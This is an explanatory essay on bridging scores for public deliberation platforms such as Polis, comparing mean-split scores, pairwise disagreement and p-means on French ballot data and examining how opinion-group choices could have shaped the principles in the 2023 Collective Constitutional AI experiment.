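One extra vote rarely matters for a statement with the typical 79 votes, but it can in a small group. If five members have voted and two agree, Polis estimates approval at 3 / 7, or 43%, and the author's automatic vote raises this to 4 / 8, or 50%. Automatic votes also help determine where prolific authors appear on the map. The convener is the extreme case, because Polis records the convener as agreeing with every seed. With 23 seeds, a convener would pass the seven-vote rule on these votes alone, even if half of the seeds contradict the other half.

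## Can bridging be scored without choosing one partition?

A Polis score depends on a single partition, which can change with a few votes or a different method. Blair and colleagues propose using many partitions taken directly from the votes, since every statement divides people into those who approve of it and those who don't. To score a statement x, they split participants by their vote on another statement y, measure x's approval rate on each side, and turn the two rates into a score. They repeat this for every other statement (99 times in a conversation with 100 statements) and average the scores. This method doesn't require drawing a map, running k-means or picking a number of groups.

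### How a mean-split score works

Let *w* be the share of participants who approve of y, *a*₁ the approval of x among them, and *a*₂ the approval of x among everyone else. The mean-split score is

score of x = average over all y of *b*(*a*₁, *a*₂; *w*),

where *b* is a formula for scoring a single split, such as the product or the minimum. (The formal definition also includes the split by x itself. All of x's approvers are then on one side, so this split adds zero under the product or the minimum and doesn't affect the ranking.)

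Blair and colleagues illustrate this with six voters and two statements, x and y. Voters 1 to 4 approve of x, voters 1 and 5 approve of y, and voter 6 approves of neither.

| Statement | Split by | Approval on each side | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y: voters 1, 5 against 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1/2 and 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| y | x: voters 1, 2, 3, 4 against 5, 6 | 1/4 and 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

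They also prove that a score has this form if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Election additivity:** if the list of statements is cut into two parts, the score on the whole list is the average of the scores on the parts, weighted by how many statements each contains.
- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter which voter cast which ballot.
- **Homogeneity:** copying every voter the same number of times leaves the score unchanged.

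The proof uses additivity to reduce the problem to one y at a time. Anonymity means that only four counts can matter: how many people approve of both statements, only x, only y, or neither. Homogeneity turns these counts into shares, which contain the same information as *w*, *a*₁ and *a*₂.

Few people would dispute anonymity or homogeneity, so the argument depends on additivity. If x scores 0.40 on ten statements about roads and 0.60 on thirty about housing, additivity requires a score of 0.55 on all forty. This rules out any method whose score depends on how votes on roads and housing combine, as Polis's groups do. Someone who thinks opinion groups are defined by such combinations has no reason to accept additivity.

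### Two formulas for a single split

The product rewards links between approvers from different groups, and the minimum rewards equal approval rates. Blair and colleagues develop a score from each idea.

**Pairwise disagreement** scores a split as

4*w*(1 − *w*) × *a*₁ × *a*₂.

This counts the pairs of people who both approve of x but are on opposite sides of y. The factor of 4 makes the highest possible score 1. In the six-voter example, one approver of x is on one side and three are on the other, so there are three pairs and x scores 4 × 3 / 36 = 1/3. Statement y has one such pair and scores 1/9.

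Averaging over all statements counts each pair of x's approvers once for every statement on which they vote differently. The score is therefore proportional to the total disagreement between pairs of x's approvers. This closely matches the definition of bridging as approval by people who disagree on other matters.

Unlike Polis's product, pairwise disagreement does not depend on which side the disapprovers are on. If 30 people on each side approve, it is 0.36 whether the 100 voters are split 70–30 or 50–50. Blair and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, it is the only formula that has this property, ranks statements as the product does when group sizes are fixed, and quadruples when both approval rates double.

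**The p-mean** averages the two approval rates but can give extra weight to the lower one:

(*w* × *a*₁ᵖ + (1 − *w*) × *a*₂ᵖ)^(1/*p*).

Here is what it gives for two equal groups with 90% and 50% approval:

| *p* | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0 (the geometric mean, as a limit) | 67% |
| −1 | 64% |
| −10 | 54% |
| −∞ | 50% |

At *p* = 1, the score is x's overall approval for every split, so the choice of groups doesn't affect it. At *p* = −∞, the score is the lower of the two groups' approval rates, which Blair and colleagues use in their main comparisons.

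Lopsided splits affect the two scores very differently. If 990 of 1,000 people approve of y, that split can contribute at most 4 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.04 under pairwise disagreement, against a maximum of 1 for an even split. The minimum gives the ten dissenters as much power as the other 990. If the same ten people are the only ones to reject 30 of 100 statements, any other statement they all reject gets zero on those 30 splits and can't average much above 70%. This could protect a tiny minority, but it could also reward ten people for rejecting nearly everything.

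### The French elections

Blair and colleagues compared the scores on the French approval ballots from 2002 and 2007, using every vote. The table shows the top five candidates by p-mean in each year.

| Candidate | Overall approval | Rank by pairwise disagreement | Rank by p-mean (minimum) | Rank by Polis procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2002** | | | | |
| Jospin | 40% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Chirac | 36% | 2 | 4 | 5 |
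| Bayrou | 33% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Chevènement | 30% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Mamère | 29% | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| **2007** | | | | |
| Bayrou | 47% | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Laguiller | 43% | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Royal | 41% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Besancenot | 22% | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Voynet | 16% | 5 | 5 | 4 |

(The name Laguiller is probably a mix-up in the data. Arlette Laguiller, a Trotskyist, won just over 1% in the real election, and 43% would fit the eventual winner, Nicolas Sarkozy, much better. The rankings depend only on the votes, so the comparison still holds.)

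The 2007 result is the strongest evidence against relying on one partition. Polis's procedure ranked Bayrou 11th out of 12 candidates, even though he had higher approval than the candidate it ranked first and his approvers disagreed with each other more than that candidate's did. His rank is hard to justify under any definition of "bridging".

In 2002, Jospin had more approvers, but Chevènement's were more varied. The p-mean and Polis scores ranked Chevènement higher, while the pairwise disagreement score ranked Jospin higher.

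Pairwise disagreement also ranked the five candidates from 2002 in exactly the order of their overall approval. This is no accident. The score is proportional to

(overall approval)² × average disagreement between approvers.

Squaring approval gives Jospin 0.16 and Chevènement 0.09, so Chevènement's approvers would have had to disagree with each other 78% more than Jospin's for the two to tie. But average disagreement ran only from about 22% to 30% across all the candidates, so the highest was less than 40% above the lowest. When candidates' approvers are about equally varied, the pairwise disagreement score ranks candidates in close to the same order as popularity. Blair and colleagues also offer a "harmonic" version that doesn't square approval, under which Chevènement's approvers would have had to disagree a third more than Jospin's.

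Their quality test counts a choice as poor if another candidate has both higher approval and more varied approvers. Choosing by pairwise disagreement always passes this test, because its formula increases with both. The test is more informative about the other two scores, which are not guaranteed to pass.

On the three small datasets of posters and tutorials, all the rankings were close, and Polis's procedure picked a different winner from the other scores only once. Its winner had 51% approval, compared with 60% for the other scores' winner, and the people who approved of it were less varied.

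### A conversation with few votes

Blair and colleagues also tried the scores on a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters and 54 statements. Each score put a different statement first:

- The p-mean chose a statement that no business should pay less than a livable wage (63% approval).
- Pairwise disagreement chose one that called the policy a good but imperfect start on income inequality (72%).
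- Polis's procedure chose a worry that customers would face higher prices and go out less (59%).

The p-mean's choice had both higher approval and more varied approvers than Polis's. But participants cast only 15.7% of the possible votes, and measuring approval of statement x across the split by statement y requires people who voted on both. If votes were missing at random, about eight of the 339 participants (0.157² × 339) would have voted on both statements in a typical pair.

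With so few people, the minimum tends to come out too low. Suppose true approval is 70% on both sides and four people on each side have voted on x. The two observed approval rates will usually differ by chance, and the lower one averages only 58%. This bias is larger for statements with fewer votes, so the raw p-mean may favour statements that many people have seen.

Blair and colleagues prove that their estimates become accurate as participants are added, but the guarantee is of little use at this scale. With 54 statements, guaranteeing estimates within 0.1 of the true score with 95% certainty takes over six million participants for the minimum and nearly two billion for pairwise disagreement. These worst-case figures assume that each statement has votes from at least 15% of participants and that neither side of any split is smaller than 15%. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers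 of participants may be unattainable. Their deletion experiment, in which both rankings stayed stable when most votes were missing, is better evidence.

### The list of statements still matters

Mean-split scores avoid choosing one partition, but they depend on which statements people write. In the example of bus lanes and student debt, which has four equal sets of people, 90% of urban people and 50% of rural people approved of X, while 90% of young people and 50% of old people approved of Y.

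Suppose six other statements divide people perfectly by place and four divide them perfectly by age. On a split by place, the minimum is 50% for X and 70% for Y. On a split by age it is the other way round. X therefore averages (6 × 50% + 4 × 70%) / 10 = 58%, and Y averages 62%. Now people submit reworded versions of the statements about age:

| Splits by place | Splits by age | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
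| 6 | 4 | 58% | 62% |
| 6 | 6 | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 8 | 61% | 59% |

(This leaves out the splits by X and Y themselves, which affect both statements equally.) Four duplicates put X ahead without anybody changing their mind. With a 60% threshold, they would also change which statement passes. With pairwise disagreement, the order also reverses at four duplicates.

The scores do at least change gradually, because adding one statement to a list of *m* can't change an average by more than 1 / (*m* + 1). In a conversation with 128 statements, that is less than one percentage point. Polis's score can change much more when an added statement leads the software to form different groups. Even a small change in the averages, however, can alter a close ranking.

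Duplicates of x itself do more harm. A copy on which everyone votes as they did on x puts all of x's approvers on one side, so x scores zero on that split. Suppose x averages 60% over 100 other statements and people add 25 copies of it. Its average falls to 60% × 100 / 125 = 48%. A rival that gets 55% on every split, including the new ones, now ranks above it. A popular bridging idea may well attract such copies, and an opponent could also submit them on purpose. (Enough copies would distort Polis's map as well.)

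Blair and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the statements are a good guide to the divides in the population. They think this is generally true on platforms like Polis, because people write more about contentious issues and moderators remove irrelevant statements. They also suggest having human moderators or a language model give less weight to platitudes and off-topic statements.

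An issue may have many statements because people have more to say about it, which seems a reasonable ground for giving it more weight. It may also have many because the organisers seeded them or because determined participants repeated themselves. Weighting by quality wouldn't fix this, since 25 clear and relevant versions of one idea would all get a high weight. Duplicates could share a single weight, but that requires deciding how similar two statements must be to count as duplicates, which raises the same problem for grouping statements as for grouping people.

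Such a correction would also break election additivity, the axiom that leads to mean-split scores. Duplicates affect these scores because the axiom requires every statement to count equally, including repeats.

### What single-statement splits miss

Splitting people by one statement at a time can hide a group defined by several opinions at once. Suppose a population divides equally into young rural, young urban, old rural and old urban people. Every young rural person rejects a statement, and everyone else approves of it. Approval is 100% among urban people and 50% among rural people, and 100% among old people and 50% among young people. The minimum is 50% in both splits, so the statement's average minimum is also 50%. A statement that half of each of the four sets approves of gets the same score, even though no set rejects it entirely. A partition into all four sets would distinguish the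 two statements, with minimums of 0% and 50%.

The scores also can't distinguish many scattered views from two hostile camps, as Blair and colleagues admit. Suppose 1,000 people approve of x and also vote on ten other statements. In one conversation, they form two camps of 500 that vote in opposite ways on all ten. In another, each person decides each of those ten votes by tossing a coin.

| | Two camps | Coin tosses |
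|---|---|---|
| Share of x's approvers who approve of each other statement | 50% | about 50% |
| Disagreements between two approvers | 10 or 0, depending on camp | usually 4 to 6 |
| Average number of disagreements | 5 | 5 |

Winning approval from two hostile camps seems a greater achievement than winning it from a crowd with no camps. But if the people who reject x also vote alike in both cases, every split gives x about the same approval rates, so its mean-split score hardly differs.

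Blair and colleagues suggest changing how the score measures the distance between two voters. They write that Euclidean distance would give more credit for bridging a polarised population. With yes-or-no votes it gives less, because it is the square root of the number of disagreements. The average distance is 1.6 for the two camps and about 2.2 for the coin-tossers. Squaring the number of disagreements would have the intended effect, with an average of 50 for the two camps and 27.5 for the coin-tossers.

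Their suggestion to use Jaccard distance, which ignores shared rejections, is more convincing, and it matters for the French ballots. The scores they use treat two people who both reject a candidate as agreeing just as much as two people who both approve. Someone who approves only of a far-left candidate and someone who approves only of a far-right one therefore agree on ten candidates out of twelve. So do someone who approves only of Royal and someone who approves of Royal, Bayrou and Voynet. Jaccard distance puts the first pair 100% apart and the second pair 67% apart. It would be more sensible for elections, where most voters reject most candidates. But shared rejections should count when people vote on statements, because rejecting a statement amounts to approving of its opposite.

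### Why not average over every possible split?

Using only the splits that statements happen to produce may look arbitrary. Endriss (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences*, raises this objection to a closely related method. That method measures how divisive a proposal is by splitting voters according to whether they rank it above or below another proposal, then comparing the proposal's score on the two sides. Endriss defines a more general version that can give any probability to any way of dividing the voters in two.

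The narrower choice is more practical, since even 20 people can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways. The more basic reason for using it to measure bridging is that if every possible split counts equally, a statement's score depends only on how many people approve of it, not on which people. Ranking statements by average minimum is then the same as ranking them by overall approval. If 70% of 1,000 people approve, for example, the approval rates in two random halves would differ by only two or three points, so the average minimum would be about 69%.

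A bridging score therefore has to give more weight to some groupings than to others, whether they come from k-means, demographic categories or the statements in the conversation.

Avoiding groups altogether can also give odd results. One could measure a proposal's divisiveness by how much its position varies across voters' rankings. Endriss considers two voters who rank five proposals and both put *e* last, which makes *e* the least divisive. Then 120 more voters arrive, one for each possible ranking. As a group they favour no proposal over any other, so they shouldn't change which is most divisive. Yet *e* now has the highest variance, because last place is far from the middle of the ranking. Endriss also proves that some reasonable-looking requirements for a measure of divisiveness can't all be met at once.

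### A scale instead of groups

Community Notes avoids a partition by placing people on a continuous scale. It learns from past ratings which contributors tend to agree, and shows a note when people at different points on the scale rate it as helpful. In its basic form, the model predicts a rating as

average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant).

If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support and the helpfulness term stays low. A note that both sides like gets a high helpfulness term, which the system uses as its bridging score. Gelauff mentions Ovadya and Thorburn's general account of bridging systems, which treats Polis as the discrete case.

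This avoids drawing a line through an even spread of opinion, but someone still has to decide how many dimensions the model uses. With one dimension, a scale from urban to rural would favour student debt over bus lanes, and a scale from young to old would do the reverse.

### Protecting coalitions instead of finding bridges

Another approach chooses a list of statements all at once. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) treat this as electing a committee, with statements as the candidates. Their basic requirement is called justified representation. If *n* people choose *k* statements, any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve of the same statement must include at least one person who approves of something on the final list.

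With 100 people and five statements, this protects every such group of 20, including groups that overlap and groups that no clustering method would find. Nobody has to identify the groups in advance. But the requirement is weak, because one satisfied member is enough for the whole group. Halpern and colleagues also use stronger versions, in which larger groups that agree on several statements can claim several places.

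Ranking by overall approval can fail badly on this measure. If 51 people approve of one set of statements and the other 49 approve of a different set, every top place goes to the majority. Whether the 49 have a claim to a place depends on the length of the list. A group needs 50 people if the list has two statements, but only 34 if it has three. The list's length therefore affects which minorities count, as the number of groups does in Polis.

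Halpern and colleagues tested several methods of choosing lists of 5, 7 and 10 statements on 13 Polis datasets, after predicting the missing votes. Lists of the most approved statements failed their check for fair representation in 38% of cases, but the true failure rate may be lower because a list can fail this check and still be fair. Their own method, which chooses which statements to show people as votes come in, passed in 83% of cases although each person voted on only 20 statements.

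Halpern and colleagues combined Reddit votes from a general politics forum and a conservative one, then selected ten comments. When they chose by overall approval, about 60% of voters approved of seven or more comments, but about 25% approved of at most one. When they used a method designed for fair representation, also with access to all the votes, about 40% approved of seven or more and less than 10% approved of at most one.

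A fair list in this sense can give each camp its favourite statements and leave out everything the camps share. In the Polis tests, Halpern and colleagues removed all statements with more than 60% approval because such statements made fair representation too easy. Grossi accordingly treats representative lists and Polis's opinion map as different ways to make sense of a debate, and adds that the lists have so far been studied almost entirely in academic work.

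In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared the two aims using Remesh dialogues about the right to protest. Their bridging method ranked opinions by their lowest approval among five self-reported political groups, from very liberal to very conservative. They measured how many people approved of none of the selected opinions, how much agreement the best one had across the political groups, and how varied the selection was.

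No method did best on every measure. With very short lists, the coalition-based methods left the fewest people unrepresented. Bridging found the most agreement across political groups, as it was designed to, and represented more people than choosing the most popular opinions did. Hafid and colleagues call it "a strong compromise" but object that it needs sensitive information about participants and depends on the quality of that information. This objection applies to their version of bridging, not to scores computed from votes alone. The main results come from only two controversial questions, though the pattern held in data from a UK citizens' assembly.

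People may prefer the coalition-based approach when they see the results. In the trial from Venkat's *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (2024), people felt better represented by the social-choice summary, which was designed to cover all perspectives, than by Polis's. The trial's third summary used a theory of argumentation to keep the comments within each perspective consistent.

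People preferred the social-choice summary, which is a good reason to use one when the aim is to tell policymakers what people care about. This preference is weaker evidence about bridging, because the trial asked people about their own concerns, not about what they shared with others. A list of common ground could do poorly on that question because it leaves out whatever only one side wants.

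## Would principles chosen for an AI system survive a different grouping?

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, asked roughly a thousand Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. They trained a language model on the rules that scored best on Polis. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, this was the first language model tuned on principles that the public had supplied collectively.

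Constitutional AI trains a model using a written list of principles called a constitution. A grader model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a given principle, and these choices guide the training. Including a statement in the list can therefore change how the model behaves.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter drew a lot of spam and off-topic statements. The filter also excluded people who pay little attention to AI, who might have formed an opinion group of their own.

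The organisers wrote 21 seed statements. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any, and could stop after 40. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper reports an average of 34 per person, which instead matches the number of votes per submitted statement.) Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which moderators kept 275. The observation rate was at most 14%, even if every vote went to one of those 275.

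Polis's standard method found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. Together, the groups have 92 more people than the 1,002 participants. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the post that announced the results, notes that its picture of the groups shows the data before invalid participants were removed, which would explain the difference.

Huang and colleagues scored the statements by group-informed consensus, the product of the estimated approval rates in the two groups. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. No threshold was obviously right, so they chose one that would give them as many distinct ideas as the constitution Anthropic had written itself, which by their count had 95 in its 58 principles. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they reached 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. After merging similar statements and rewording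 them as instructions, they had 75 principles.

Anthropic says that these statements passed a threshold of consensus within both groups. The scores support this. Each score is the product of the two groups' estimated approval rates, which can't exceed the lower rate, so a score of 0.723 requires an estimated approval of at least 72% in each group.

That holds for the two groups that Polis found. Huang and colleagues don't report any runs with other groups, and they list "sensitivity analyses on methodological choices" as future work.

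### How much room did the grouping have?

Even without the votes, we can work out which statements a different division into two groups could have moved across 0.723. A statement scores lowest when all its dissenters are in the smaller group. It scores highest when they are all in the larger group, if the groups are clearly unequal in size, or when they are spread evenly, if the groups are equal.

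| Sizes of the two groups | Never reaches 0.723 if overall approval is below | Always reaches it if overall approval is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 85.0% | 86.2% |
| 65–35 (about the reported sizes) | 82.0% | 90.3% |
| 80–20 | 77.8% | 94.5% |

(The figures use raw approval rates and assume that the people who voted on a statement divide in these proportions.)

With two equal groups, the score depends almost entirely on overall approval, so regrouping could hardly change the list. With the reported group sizes, regrouping could determine whether any statement with between 82% and 90% approval is on the list.

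The typical statement was probably in that range. Huang and colleagues measured how contested each statement was as 1 minus the gap between its shares of agree and disagree votes. The median was 0.25, or 0.23 after adjusting for passes. A statement with 83% agreement, 8% disagreement and 9% passes would have these values. If both groups voted alike on it, it would score 0.69, close to the median score.

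The broad agreement among participants, which Huang and colleagues rightly stress, doesn't make the selection robust. The constitution included a little under half of the statements, so the cut-off fell just above the median, where many statements probably have similar scores. A cut-off of 0.85 would have produced a shorter constitution and narrowed the range in which the grouping matters to 90–95% approval.

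The scores near the cut-off were also imprecise. The average statement had at most 139 votes, about 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. If 85% of the voters in each group approved of it, the standard error of its score would be about 0.05. Statements at 0.70 and 0.75 could easily have changed places if a different thousand people had voted, even with the same two groups.

### Seeds, duplicates and scary stories

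Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that their seed statements made much difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But at least nine of the 21 are recognisable in the constitution, some of them merged with participants' statements.

The seed statements may have had more effect on the groups. Divisive statements have the most influence on the map, and the organisers had labelled eight of their seeds potentially controversial. Two of these were that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues cite both as examples of statements that failed for lack of consensus across the groups. They might have failed under any grouping, but they may also have helped determine how participants were divided into groups, and every other statement's score depended on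 that division.

Ideas that participants had submitted many times were more likely to survive a different grouping. About a dozen of the statements that Huang and colleagues merged concerned accuracy and honesty, so honesty would have stayed in the constitution even if several of them had dropped below the cut-off. An idea expressed in only one statement would have been lost if that statement had dropped below it.

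Under one principle, the model should choose the response that is "least scary". When Huang and colleagues asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while the one trained on Anthropic's constitution told one. If the statement behind that principle scored close to 0.723, the way Polis grouped the participants may have determined whether the model tells scary stories.

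Most swaps would probably be harder to notice. The two constitutions shared only about half of their concepts, yet the models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The clearest measured difference was that the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Replacing five or ten of the 75 principles would probably not show up in such tests, but it would still matter to the claim that the public chose the list.

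Huang and colleagues mention that, instead of applying a cut-off, one could keep all the statements and use their scores to weight how often each one guides the training. A statement whose score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 under another grouping would then lose a little influence instead of all of it.

### Policies that went back to the public

Konya and colleagues used their groups at an earlier stage. Each of their three policies for AI assistants took about two weeks and roughly $10,000 to produce.

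For each policy, 250 to 300 people answered open questions on Remesh. The researchers picked the answers with the highest minimum-group approval across demographic segments, and GPT-4 turned these into 30 to 40 candidate clauses. The software then ranked the clauses by multiplying how strongly an answer supported the clause by that answer's minimum-group approval. In one example, the support was 0.8 and the minimum approval was 0.6, which gives a score of 0.48. If the minimum had been 0.5 under a different set of segments, the clause would have scored 0.40 and ranked lower.

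After that, the grouping had less and less influence. The facilitators chose 7 to 15 clauses by hand, experts revised them, and a second panel commented on the result. One clause, which ranks medical sources by trustworthiness, came from a doctor's feedback rather than from any bridging answer. It got 64% support in the final vote, one of the lowest figures in the medical policy.

The policy process's main advantage over the constitution is its final vote by newly recruited people, in which every demographic segment gave each policy at least 70% support. The policies were therefore acceptable to all of those segments, whatever the first grouping had left out or let in. Huang and colleagues report no such vote on their 75 principles, the merged and reworded versions that the model was trained on.

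But a final vote can't add a clause that another grouping would have put forward. The segment figures also cover each policy as a whole, so they don't show whether every clause had majority support in every segment. The least popular clause had 63% support overall but could have fallen below half in some segment.

### Has practice changed since?

More recent exercises at the large AI companies give the public a different role. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how the company's models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out their intended behaviour. Participants largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some parts where they didn't.

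This design starts with the company's text, and the public's views can lead to amendments. It doesn't require opinion groups, but it does need a rule for how much disagreement, and from whom, is enough to change the text. That rule raises the same question of how to define groups.

In a follow-up dataset from OpenAI, participants rated criteria for good answers, using positive numbers for "do this" and negative numbers for "avoid this". Participants could also write their own criteria, but no other participant saw them. A single rating isn't enough to calculate a group's approval rate, so no bridging score can find common ground among the criteria participants wrote.

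In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in public feedback of this kind. Anthropic's current constitution has a different origin from the 2023 experiment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits named authors, several Claude models and other contributors, and thanks Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. The credits don't mention a public vote.

These companies mostly no longer need a bridging score, because they have stopped picking principles from a ranked list of public statements. They haven't settled how to choose the groups for such a score, so anyone who returns to the 2023 approach will face that problem again.

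### A test for anyone who has the votes

Gelauff advises organisers to analyse a conversation again after it has closed. Before they do, they can clean the data and decide what they want to learn from the groups. Gelauff doesn't prescribe a method, but the following test is one option. It produces a figure for each statement instead of a single new list.

1. **Prepare the votes.** Blank out the statements that moderators rejected and those that only describe the voter, as Polis does before clustering. Check the signs as well. According to Gelauff, Polis's database stores an agree as −1 and a disagree as +1, while the exported files have them the other way round.
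2. **Sort the statements by overall approval.** Choose a threshold and the smallest group that counts. The bounds derived earlier then show which statements pass under every grouping and which pass under none. Only the rest depend on the grouping.
3. **Regroup the participants.** Use several projections, several clustering methods and every number of groups from two to five. Three projections, two methods and four numbers of groups make 24 groupings. One can add splits by people's answers to a few hand-picked statements, a possibility that the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* mentions. When judging a statement, leave it out of the data that form the groups, so that it doesn't help to create the divide it has to cross.
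4. **Vary the data.** Repeat each grouping on, say, 50 random samples of 80% of the participants, and drop a tenth of the statements each time. Drop whole topics as well as single statements, so that near-duplicates go together.
5. **Count.** For each statement, report the share of runs in which it passes, separately for each grouping.

If the organisers want a list of fixed length, as Huang and colleagues did, a statement passes a run when it ranks high enough. Using ranks also avoids the problem that products shrink as the number of groups grows.

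In this invented example, 1,000 people each voted on three statements about an AI assistant. A statement needs 60% approval in every group, and every group must have at least 200 members. For each of four groupings, the table gives each statement's lowest approval in any group, followed by the results of 100 random samples.

| Grouping | Group sizes | "Admit when unsure" | "Refuse to give medical advice" | "Obey every instruction" |
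|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (overall approval) | 1,000 | 94% | 72% | 55% |
| k-means, two groups | 600, 400 | 92% | 66% | 49% |
| k-means, three groups | 400, 350, 250 | 88% | 50% | 41% |
| Hierarchical, two groups | 700, 300 | 90% | 51% | 52% |
| Network, three groups | 400, 300, 300 | 91% | 65% | 44% |
| Runs passed, in the order above | | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 96, 3, 6, 95 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Share of all 400 runs | | 100% | 50% | 0% |

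Clustering wasn't needed to decide whether the first and third statements pass, because 94% is above the 92% that guarantees a pass with these settings and 55% is below the threshold.

The second statement passes in half the runs, but that share depends on which groupings the analyst tries, so it doesn't mean the statement is half as good a bridge as the first. Adding a fifth grouping much like the hierarchical one would lower the share to about 41%.

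The four separate results are more informative. The statement passes nearly always under two groupings and almost never under the other two, so the result depends little on the choice of participants and mostly on whether some 250 to 300 people, only half of whom approve, count as a group. The organisers can check how those people voted on other statements to decide whether they share a position. If the statement had passed about half the time under every grouping, its lowest group approval would be close to 60%, and more votes would help.

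### Measuring how different two groupings are

When a verdict changes, it helps to know how much the groups changed too. The adjusted Rand index is a standard measure of this. It is calculated from pairs of people, so the groups' names don't affect it, and the two groupings can have different numbers of groups.

Let *S* be the number of pairs who are together in both groupings. Let *P* and *Q* be the numbers of pairs who are together in the first and in the second, and *N* the number of all pairs. If the groupings had nothing to do with each other, one would expect *E* = *PQ* / *N* pairs to be together in both. The index is

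(*S* − *E*) / ((*P* + *Q*)/2 − *E*).

It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and it can be slightly negative.

Suppose 100 people form two groups of 50, and in a second grouping five people from each side have changed places. There are 4,950 pairs. Each grouping keeps 2,450 of them together, and 2,000 are together in both. The expected number is 2,450 × 2,450 / 4,950 = 1,213, so the index is

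(2,000 − 1,213) / (2,450 − 1,213) = 0.64.

The index is 0.64 even though nine out of ten people are still on the same side, because it compares pairs of people and corrects for agreement expected by chance. Two unrelated splits into halves would agree on about half of all pairs.

A high index doesn't guarantee that the consensus list is stable. In this example, five people have left each group of 50 and five others have joined, so approval in either group can change by at most 10 points. Now suppose that nobody changes sides, but the second grouping splits one group of 50 into two groups of 25. The index rises to 0.75, but approval can change by more. If 30 of the 50 approve of a statement, the split could put 25 of them in one half and five in the other, and the lowest approval in any group would fall from 60% to 20%.

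The index is therefore best used alongside the pass rates, to help explain them. If two groupings have an index near 1 and a statement passes under only one of them, the statement was probably close to the threshold. If the index is near 0, the two methods have found different divides, and the organisers have to work out what each divide is about.

### Running it on the constitution

Huang and colleagues have published the anonymised votes and the notebook they used to build the constitution, so others can run this test on the original data. Each run would rank the 275 statements again and select from the highest-ranked down until it had 95 ideas.

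It makes sense to count ideas as well as statements, because the model learns from the merged principles. Honesty would probably appear in almost every run's constitution. The principles to check first are those that rest on a single statement with a score near 0.72, along with the statements just below the cut-off that might have replaced them. One set of runs should leave out the eight controversial seeds to test whether the divide came from the participants. If the two groups change much, the organisers had a larger part in creating the divide than they thought.

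## Which groups ought a bridging score to respect?

People whose favourite statement just missed the list may complain that the groups were arbitrary. They could mean that other groupings fit the votes equally well, that the grouping makes sense only for a particular purpose, or that nothing justifies it. Only the third is a reason to throw the result away, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

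In the example of bus lanes and student debt, the votes divided people equally well by age and by place. If the council running the conversation plans to build the bus lanes in town and make country people pay part of the cost, it has a good reason to ask whether country people approve. That reason comes from the plan, since votes show who agrees with whom but not who will pay or whom earlier councils ignored.

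The votes can also split participants clearly into groups that a bridging score shouldn't use. If participants write thirty statements about angling, the clearest divide on the map may be between people who fish and people who don't. That wouldn't justify treating anglers as a separate group when scoring statements about bus lanes.

Even a clear purpose leaves some choices about how to define groups open. Nothing makes 18 a better voting age than 17½, but a country has to set one, and everyone knows in advance what it is. Organisers who group people by age can likewise defend ending the youngest group at 24 or at 29, but not trying both and keeping the one that lets their statement pass.

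### Which divides matter?

The Computational Democracy Project defends opinion groups as a useful summary, but two different ways of grouping the same participants can both be useful. Group-informed consensus also lets a group keep a statement off the list of consensus statements, so the choice of groups needs a better justification than usefulness.

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) ask how to tell divides that are relevant to bridging, such as deep political ones, from harmless ones, such as the divide between librarians and people who like fishing. They leave the question open, but their definition of bridging suggests part of an answer. Bridging aims to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, so a divide matters more when trust is missing.

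Votes on statements measure differences of opinion, not trust, and people can disagree about policy without disliking each other. Ovadya and Thorburn describe a short survey called a feeling thermometer, in which people rate political parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They discuss it as a way to judge whether online content reduces hostility, but organisers could also use it to compare divides. Suppose taxi drivers rate each other at 80 and Uber drivers at 25, while librarians rate each other at 75 and anglers at 70. The gaps of 55 and 5 points would be a reason to use the first divide and ignore the second.

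The relevant divide can also change from one statement to the next. Suppose country people would pay for the bus lanes and old people for the debt relief. Each statement has only 50% approval among the people who would pay for it, but passes a 60% threshold when the organisers group people by the other divide. Polis and Remesh normally judge all statements by the same groups, so they can miss low approval among the people who would pay. Using all four combinations of age and place would make both statements fail, but it would also make it harder for every other statement to pass.

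Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single partition because it may miss important divides, and this example supports them. They propose averaging over the splits produced by all the statements, which gives no divide special status. That suits a conversation in which nobody knows which divide matters most, but it can go wrong when the most important divide is common knowledge.

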